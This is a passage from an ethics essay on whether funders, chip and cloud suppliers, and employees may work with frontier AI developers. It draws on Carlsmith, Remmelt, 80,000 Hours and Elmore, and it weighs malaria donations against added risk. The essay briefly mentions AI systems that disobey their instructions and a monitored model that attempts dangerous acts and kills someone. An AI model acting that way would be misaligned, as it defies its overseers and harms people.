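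### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

When Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in 2025, he conceded a lot to his critics. He put the probability that the technology built by such companies will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more. Even 10% means about 820 million expected deaths among people now alive. He also thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in the disaster, and that everyone who works there should face this.

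He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He believed that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought its medical and economic benefits didn't currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build it was that someone else might do so anyway. He favoured coordinated restraint to stop anyone from building it until people understood much better how to do so safely.

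His job at Anthropic was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He admitted that this work might remove less risk than it seems to, because most of the danger could come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't do much about those. But he added that a system could also cause a catastrophe while obeying bad instructions, and that the line between obeying and disobeying isn't always clear.

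Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he didn't think his decision to join depended on this. He reasoned that an employee by default strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one will usually do harm. But a particular employee's work can have the opposite effect. He thought Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, were probably right to be there. He thought the same of some safety researchers at organisations he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

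This is plausible as a claim about consequences. A doctor who treats prisoners in a brutal jail may do good even though the jail does harm. But Carlsmith acknowledged in a footnote that the claim leaves open whether the work is deontologically permissible, meaning that it breaks no duty that can forbid an act even when the act would do more good than harm. He also asked whether people in his position should choose as if setting a policy for everyone like them. He didn't try to settle either question and relied on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some of the people he knew at AI companies were acting rightly.

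That intuition is some evidence, but it is about people he knew and was about to join. A better argument would be that he is like Anna, because he lowers the same people's risk of the same harm from the same model. That argument fits instructions that stop Claude from helping to build weapons, but not work that mainly makes Claude a better product, or the trust that a respected philosopher lends a company by joining it. Carlsmith said he was publishing his reservations partly so that people wouldn't overestimate how far he endorsed Anthropic.

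Greg Colbourn commented that Carlsmith's post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He thought Carlsmith's answers were much weaker than the worries they addressed, and that Carlsmith knew deep down that the job was unconscionable. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that Carlsmith just disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the arguments were. Chappell is right that accusing someone of bad faith doesn't refute their argument.

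Colbourn's better point was that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the developers from outside, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. Unruh considers a similar complaint about Anna, who could filter the river without adding any waste. She answers that Anna may have other reasons to do that, but the duty against doing harm does not forbid her to both add waste and filter the river. The safety researcher could give the same answer if accused of breaching a strict duty, but it would not meet the objection that she could do more good elsewhere. If she could remove 1.5 units of risk by working from outside, without adding any, that would be better than adding one unit and removing two.

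Carlsmith did discuss whether people should push for restraint from outside AI companies. He thought developers were well placed to promote it in some ways, such as by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do so if that would badly hurt its business. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would make that the right decision. The post doesn't specify them, so it is hard to tell how much risk Carlsmith could expect to remove by strengthening the company's willingness to stop.

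Colbourn also cited an automated review that faulted the post for saying too little about how safety researchers might all talk themselves into similar justifications. This is a fair criticism of safety researchers as a group, though it proves nothing about Carlsmith. He at least made some effort to protect his judgement. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave, and to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. He also negotiated the freedom to write about most AI topics without the company's approval.

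### Is safety research at developers harmful?

Some critics think that even the best safety jobs at developers are in the bottom row of the table. Remmelt, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), argued that safety researchers can't keep up, because other engineers are constantly making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argued that safety research makes AI more powerful. Better ways of inspecting and controlling models help companies to sell them, and studying a dangerous ability may inspire someone else to build it.

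His third reason was that competition changes what the researchers do. Managers can order them to work on products, and long hours among highly paid colleagues make it harder to think independently. Finally, he accused developers of "safety-washing", or using their safety work to recruit idealistic staff, win over politicians and reassure customers.

The claim that safety research makes AI more powerful is the strongest of these. Researchers developed the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the systems do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. If a method like this adds two units of risk and removes one, the fact that one act does both doesn't justify it, because everyone is still in greater danger. But this is only one example, and a test that reveals a dangerous flaw before release may not make a model any more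 useful.

Remmelt gave less support for his other claims. If control methods can't keep up, researchers remove almost no risk, but he didn't defend this sweeping prediction at length. His evidence that managers redirect researchers included a second-hand report about Google, which he said he couldn't confirm. Developers do advertise their safety work, but it's hard to know how many recruits or customers they would lose without it. Even if all four effects are real, Remmelt didn't show that they add up to more risk than the research removes.

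An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that working at a developer, even outside its safety team, could be the best career step for some 80,000 Hours readers. Another commenter argued, much as George's older colleague did, that if a safety-minded researcher refuses a job, someone less concerned about the danger will take it, and the developer will still advertise its safety work almost as effectively. He thought worried employees could also change an organisation's beliefs, and that engineers might be especially persuasive because people whose whole job is to worry about safety are easy to dismiss.

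Remmelt answered that considering one person's decision at a time is too narrow. If careers advisers stopped recommending these jobs, he argued, a whole community might realise that the work is harmful and try to restrict it. He would rather see less talented people take the jobs. He and the commenter could both be right. One researcher who refuses a job probably won't start a boycott, and she may leave the position to someone worse. But if every safety researcher reasons this way and accepts the job, developers will have all the talent and credibility they need, and everyone may be in more danger than if the researchers had refused together.

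## Work out what the duty requires: refuse, set conditions, stay or leave

A contributor can always meet a strict duty against enabling harm by refusing to contribute. But refusing may give up a chance to make the developer safer, so funders, suppliers and employees have reason to ask whether they could contribute on terms that respect the duty. This question arises only if the developer exposes the public to serious danger without justification, because otherwise contributors need no special terms.

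### Grants with conditions

The foundation with $20 million could refuse to give it, restrict what the developer spends it on, or ask for a say in the developer's decisions. If it refuses, it doesn't enable any harm the developer does, even if another donor pays instead.

As with the grant for offices, a restriction helps only if it changes what the developer does. Suppose the foundation pays an independent laboratory $20 million to test the developer's models. If the developer had planned to spend $2 million of its own on testing, it can now spend that money on training instead. If it does, a tenth of the grant has in effect funded the dangerous work. The foundation can prevent this by requiring the developer to still spend its own $2 million on testing.

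The foundation could also make payment depend on the developer's conduct. It might pay $5 million at the start of each of four years, and stop if the developer releases a model that has failed its tests. If that happens in the second year, the foundation withholds $10 million, but the $10 million it has already paid may have helped to train the model. Because staged payments limit the foundation's contribution but don't undo it, the foundation respects the duty only if it has good reason at the outset to expect the developer to keep to the terms.

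A board seat, such as the one Open Philanthropy obtained at OpenAI, gives a funder some influence but rarely control. One director out of nine can argue against a release but can't stop it. Even a majority with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive may have less power than employees who threaten to leave. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), he regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board.

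Having a say also makes a funder more responsible for what happens. If the director whom the foundation appoints to the developer's board votes to release a dangerous model, the foundation can't blame the developer alone, because it took part in the decision. If he votes against the release and is outvoted, the foundation should stop funding the developer. A veto over releases would be better than a board seat, but a developer that can raise billions elsewhere is unlikely to grant one for $20 million. Even Google and Nvidia, which had much more to bargain with, took Anthropic shares without votes.

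### Conditions of sale

Suppliers can set conditions too. The chipmaker might agree to sell the developer 50,000 chips only if independent testers can examine each model before its release. It could deliver 10,000 chips at a time and stop if the developer turned the testers away. A developer that broke the agreement after two deliveries would still have 20,000 chips, and the chipmaker couldn't get them back. A cloud company with the same condition in its contract could cut off the developer's access within hours. The cloud company can therefore enforce the condition more effectively, but it also has less excuse if it learns of a breach and does nothing.

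A condition is worth little if the supplier can't check it or wouldn't enforce it. The pharmacy in the morphine case would have behaved no better by making the doctor sign a promise to obey the law. Enforcement can also be expensive. If a cloud company earns $10 billion a year from a developer, suspending the contract for three months costs it $2.5 billion. Under a strict duty the company would have to accept that loss, much as the factory owner with the poisoned well had to stop production if she couldn't filter her waste.

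Suppliers will object that a rival would sell the same chips with no conditions. If so, a small chipmaker that sets conditions will probably just lose the sale. Losing it is no worse morally, since refusing to sell was always the surest way to keep the duty, but it makes the public no safer. A dominant chipmaker can achieve more by imposing the same testing condition on every developer. No developer would then fall behind the others by accepting it, which removes their main excuse for hurrying.

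### Which jobs to take

Careers advisers have worked out more detailed guidance for employees than anyone has for funders or suppliers. 80,000 Hours published its advice in June 2023 and, as of September 2026, had last revised it substantially in August 2024. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs, though it still thought some people should take them.

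Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effects include speeding up progress towards transformative AI, at least until someone works out how to build such systems safely. By its account, the overwhelming majority of jobs at developers have this effect. Engineers who make models larger probably speed up progress the most. People who fine-tune finished models or build products with them contribute less directly, although good products attract investment, which pays for more research.

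The advice is about effects and doesn't mention enabling, but it can be set beside a strict duty:

| Job | Advice from 80,000 Hours | Under a strict duty against enabling harm |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | Avoid, with some exceptions | Refuse, even at a large cost in salary |
| Sales, fundraising, communications | Avoid, unless the company's leaders and structure deserve great trust | Refuse if the work mainly brings in money for dangerous training |
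| Protecting models from theft | Probably good even at an irresponsible company | Usually permissible, because the work itself makes the public safer |
| Safety research | Often among the best jobs available | Permissible if it leaves nobody in greater danger |

Security is the most interesting of these because it can also prevent harm. Someone who guards the explosives at a reckless quarry helps it stay open, but she also keeps the explosives away from thieves. Her neighbours would probably rather she took the job. She couldn't use that to defend taking it if the quarry would otherwise have to close because it couldn't get a licence without her.

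80,000 Hours allows several exceptions to its rule. An unusually responsible developer might set an example to the industry, warn the public credibly about dangers, or use early AI systems to defend against later ones. If that justifies the developer's work, its employees don't breach a strict duty by helping it. But they need evidence, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to look for commitments that require a company to give something up, instead of relying on what the company and its staff say about themselves. It gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of good influence, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, so anyone relying on this example now should check what remains of the policy.

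A second exception rests on what researchers call a hardware overhang. If progress in software slows while the world's computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could run on far more machines and spread much faster. Some acceleration now might make the eventual transition less abrupt. The argument holds only if computing power grows at about the same rate whatever developers do, but they are among its main buyers. 80,000 Hours itself says that Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures undermines OpenAI's use of the argument. An engineer who helps a developer grow will usually also help it buy more chips.

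The third exception is that someone might take a harmful job for a while to learn skills for later safety work. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to the total, and the adviser thought the later benefits to safety were likely to be much larger. The adviser added that this reasoning doesn't apply to large labs or funders.

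But a small share of an enormous risk can still be serious. Suppose 6,000 researchers together add one percentage point a year to the chance of everyone dying. Each researcher's equal share would be 1 in 600,000, or nearly 14,000 expected deaths a year. The adviser avoids this conclusion by claiming that faster progress today reduces safety only slightly, so the dispute is about that claim, not the size of the share. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, though it doesn't say the argument is always wrong. Under a strict duty, the argument looks weak because her later safety work does nothing for people who face a greater risk in the meantime.

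80,000 Hours doubts that the next candidate would do the work equally well if you refused the job. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that developers are short of talent, so another recruit probably increases the amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it. Only this last argument concerns the kind of involvement. It matches the verdict on Franz the torturer, and it would still hold if every recruit were perfectly replaceable.

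The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded it and is now married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses all this. It based its view on three surveys of people it considers experts, many of whom presumably know people at the developers. None of this refutes the advice, which is unflattering to the companies, but it is a reason to check the exceptions more carefully than the rule.

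### The case against taking any job

Some critics think nobody should join a frontier developer in any role. They argue that developers mainly produce more capable models and that none has a workable plan for controlling AI that surpasses people. Like Remmelt, they expect a developer to favour safety research that helps it sell models or look responsible.

Their best argument is against joining a developer in order to blow the whistle. Many people hope that as employees they will be able to warn the world at a critical moment. But companies will probably restrict their most alarming findings to senior staff, so a newcomer won't see them. She is also likely to get only one chance, because her employer can move her away from sensitive work after she speaks out. And there may never be an obvious moment to speak, because evidence that seems damning to an engineer may not persuade a politician.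 She might keep waiting for something clearer until it is too late.

The critics also doubt that anyone needs these jobs for the experience, since a person good enough to get one could already do good research elsewhere. More places now offer such work, and 80,000 Hours recommends several, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research. But it also says that developers can offer researchers stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. A researcher who needs to study an unreleased model may have to work for the company that built it.

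This case is strong against capabilities jobs and against joining only to be a future whistleblower, but weaker as a reason to refuse every job. Even if no developer has an adequate plan, someone who stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model may make everyone safer. To rule out her job, the critics would have to show that her work does more harm, by keeping the developer going or making it look respectable, than it prevents by stopping thefts.

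### "Selling out"

Effective altruists have argued for years about how to treat friends who take these jobs. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked them not to judge people who work on safety at large developers. Eevee argued that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job, and that nobody yet knows which approach to safety will work.

Most of those who replied disagreed, at least in part. One commenter, Larks, said he would tell a friend not to drive drunk whether or not the friend had asked for advice. Another, levin, pointed out that people who act in good faith need to hear that others think their work is dangerous. These replies make a convincing case for voicing criticism, but they don't show that safety staff do anything wrong. Larks also thought it was often good for effective altruists to work at these companies.

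Habryka, another commenter, pointed out that job titles can mislead, because a developer can call a position "AI safety" and then give the person work that mainly earns the company money. If the label alone attracts the most idealistic candidates, it makes recruiting easier without making anything safer. A candidate should therefore ask what she would do in her first six months, who could reassign her, and whether the company would delay a product because of what she found.

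Two years later Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told people at frontier developers to quit, including those who had joined to make the companies safer. She thought it had made sense to put safety-minded people into OpenAI in 2016, when it was small. But she argued that one idealist can't influence a company with a thousand employees, obligations to investors and competitors to beat, and that the company will influence her instead. She thought the worst effect was that staff, applicants and their friends avoid criticising developers in public, so the movement loses people who could have pressed for regulation.

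One commenter supported her by pointing out that almost everyone thinks they influence other people more than other people influence them, but across a whole group the two must balance. Many of the people who expect to change a developer must therefore be wrong. An employee can't tell from this whether she is one of them, but it should make her less confident in her own influence.

Defenders of working at a developer listed several benefits, including well-resourced safety research, the chance to influence how companies use powerful systems, and the ability to alert governments. One argued that people listen more to those who have worked at a developer. He thought that a safety paper from Google DeepMind had affected public debate much more than it would have if an unknown group had published it. Elmore replied that she would rather persuade the public that it is wrong to keep training bigger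 models before anyone knows they are safe.

Someone then asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left at once. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the companies, because she didn't think these employees were making them safer. Her answer makes it easier for them to leave but gives them less reason to think that leaving will help. Another commenter asked why companies would pay so much for people who made no difference, and a third replied that these employees could be making the companies richer without making them safer. If so, staff who joined to reduce the danger are supplying means to increase it, and they have the same reason to stop as any other engineer there.

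### Leaving a developer

An engineer who resigns from a risky AI developer stops contributing to a dangerous project, but a safety researcher who resigns from the same developer may be withdrawing protection that she herself provided.

Suppose the researcher's job is to read a model's logs every day and stop it if it attempts anything dangerous. She resigns, nobody takes over, and a month later the model kills someone. On McMahan's factors she allows the death, because she provided the protection herself and it needed her continued work. So her duty to stay is only a duty to aid. She may leave if the job is making her ill or pays far less than she could earn elsewhere, but she probably should stay another month if that would be only a small burden and would give the company time to replace her.

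How an employee leaves can affect whether she does harm or merely allows it. Suppose she has written a program that monitors the model without any help from her. If she deletes it on her last day, then on McMahan's account she does harm, even though she wrote it, because it was already working and could have continued without her. If her colleagues went ahead with a risky experiment because she had promised to supervise it, she also owes them enough notice to stop it.

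The engineer has no such protection to withdraw. Her duty is to stop supplying the developer, so she must leave even if it is expensive. Developers often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years. Suppose she would get $1 million in shares over four years and leaves after one, giving up $750,000. That money is payment for three more years of work that she has a strict duty not to do, so losing it doesn't excuse her for staying. But a safety researcher wouldn't have to stay if staying meant giving up $750,000.

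Leaving may not be enough if the engineer knows of a mistake in her code that could kill patients. Like the woman with the poisoned teapot, she must give a warning, even if that means staying another week. Her employer may make this difficult. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise it or to reveal that the agreements existed. An engineer offered such an agreement should have refused to sign if signing would have stopped her from giving the warning, even if refusing meant losing shares.

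What a researcher learns about her work can give her a duty to stop doing it, even if she was previously free to stay or leave. If she thinks her work removes twice as much risk as it adds, she makes everyone a little safer by staying but has no strict duty to stay. If she then learns that the company uses her methods mainly to sell more powerful models, and that her work adds twice as much risk as it removes, she is putting people in danger and must resign or move to different work.

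It can be hard to tell how much protection a researcher withdraws by leaving, as with OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. If the team had been close to making OpenAI's models safer, those who left withdrew important protection. But OpenAI had already withdrawn most of that protection if the team could achieve little without the computing power.

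Where people go after leaving also matters. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left, partly because of differences over safety, and founded another developer, Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* cites both as examples and tells staff at AI developers that they have influence that "may disappear soon". It also mentions current OpenAI employees who questioned the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments.

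An employee who intends to leave if things get bad enough should decide beforehand what "bad enough" means. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that employees announce "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would definitely leave. He also suggested that they live on much less than their salary and keep friends outside the company, much as Carlsmith planned to do. If Elmore is right that these jobs gradually change people's minds, employees will choose their red lines better in their first week than in their third year.

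### Could malaria donations justify the job?

Suppose the engineer takes the capabilities job and gives $200,000 of her extra $350,000 a year to malaria prevention. The other $150,000 goes on tax and the cost of living near the developer, so she is no richer than she would have been elsewhere. She isn't being greedy, and her donations will save children who would otherwise die.

According to *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for about $4,000 on average when they paid for seasonal malaria medicine, and for about $5,500 when they paid for mosquito nets. The engineer's $200,000 would therefore save between 36 and 50 lives a year. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* gives a similar, more recent estimate. It describes a $276 million grant in 2026 for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo,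 which GiveWell expects to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100 or so. GiveWell also thinks that somebody would have distributed half of those nets anyway, so replaceability matters to malaria donors too.

If every $5,000 she donates saves a life, she saves 40 people a year. The table compares those 40 lives with the deaths she should expect from various amounts of added AI risk. It counts each death three times if she enables it and ten times if she does the harm herself. Both weights are invented, and ten is probably too low for doing harm, since few people would kill one person to save ten.

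| Added chance of everyone dying, per year of work | Expected deaths | If she does harm | If she enables it | If she merely allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| 1 in 300 million | 27 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | Wrong | Wrong | Refusing the job saves more people |

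The classification matters most in the middle rows. The donations stop being enough at about 1 in 2 billion if she does harm, 1 in 600 million if she enables it and 1 in 200 million if she only allows it.

These limits are lower than they may look. Suppose 6,000 researchers share the blame equally. The engineer's share would exceed 1 in 600 million if together they added more than about 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of everyone dying. That threshold is a thousandth of the one percentage point in the earlier illustration. So most people who believe developers are dangerous enough to raise the question should conclude that malaria donations don't justify the job, at least if it counts as enabling. Someone who thinks the whole industry adds only one in a million a year could reasonably disagree.

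The donations may also save fewer lives in future. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028. Reid acknowledged that GiveWell's grants become less cost-effective at the margin as funding grows, because the best opportunities are funded first. If the cost of saving a life doubled to $10,000, the engineer would save 20 people a year instead of 40, and each of her limits would halve.

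Defenders of the job could point out that the nets help the people who receive them far more than the engineer's work might harm them. A net costs about $6, and the running totals in the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) work out at 1.8 people per net. At $5,500 per life saved, each person's chance of dying falls by about 1 in 1,650. That is about 600,000 times the one-in-a-billion risk that the engineer might add, so these people have good reason to want her to take the job. But a retired teacher in Norway gets the same added risk and no net. The donations don't make him safer, just as Clara's app didn't protect pedestrians.

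The table also rests on the assumption that saving other people can justify supplying a wrongdoer at all. Habryka thought that doing capabilities work in order to donate the salary was "even more reprehensible" than Sam Bankman-Fried stealing from customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and giving the money to charity. He later conceded that an average capabilities researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried did, because each researcher adds so little to the risk, and that most people shouldn't react to the two the same way. The concession seems right, but fraud is still a useful comparison, because few people think a thief may keep stealing as long as he saves enough children with the proceeds.

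Elmore's more practical reply to the argument from donations was that these employees could earn comparable salaries elsewhere. If the engineer could find a harmless job that let her give away $180,000 a year, working for the developer would let her save only four more people. She would have to weigh those four, not all 40, against the deaths she might help to cause.

Funders can face the same choice on a larger scale. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in October 2026 that Coefficient Giving had pledged to give it future equity from Coefficient's investments in AI and biosecurity. Whether such an investment resembles the engineer's job depends on what the company does. Owning a share in a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities needs no justification, but buying new shares in a reckless developer would be hard to justify even if all the profit paid for malaria nets.

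### Where to give after refusing

A strict duty not to contribute takes priority over the duty to aid, so the engineer can't justify taking the job just by adding up the lives her donations save. But she fully meets the strict duty by turning down the job, and it doesn't require her to give money to AI safety or anything else.

The duty not to drive drunk is stricter than the duty to give to charity, but that doesn't mean a sober driver should support road-safety campaigns instead of buying mosquito nets. She hasn't endangered anyone, so when she chooses between charities, she is choosing whom to help, and other people's recklessness doesn't by itself make its victims more worth saving than children with malaria. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that AI risk deserves donations more urgently than malaria because it involves wrongdoing.

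An engineer who has refused the job and has $10,000 to give can choose between malaria prevention and a campaign for safety laws by how much good each would do, since her strict duty favors neither. At $5,000 per life, malaria prevention would save two people. If the campaign would use the money to reduce everyone's risk of dying by one in a billion, it would save about eight people in expectation. That is a good reason to prefer the campaign if she is confident in the estimate, but if she thinks it is little better than a guess, she can reasonably choose malaria prevention.

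If the engineer spent two years speeding up a reckless developer's training before she resigned, she helped to create a danger that may still exist, and she owes something to the people who face it. Donating malaria nets doesn't meet that obligation, because it does nothing to make AI safer. She should first do what she can to reduce the danger, perhaps by telling regulators what she knows or by giving some of her earnings to people who are working on it. On Barry and Øverland's view of compensation this could be expensive, but neither they nor anyone else has worked out how much an engineer owes for adding a very small risk to everyone's life.
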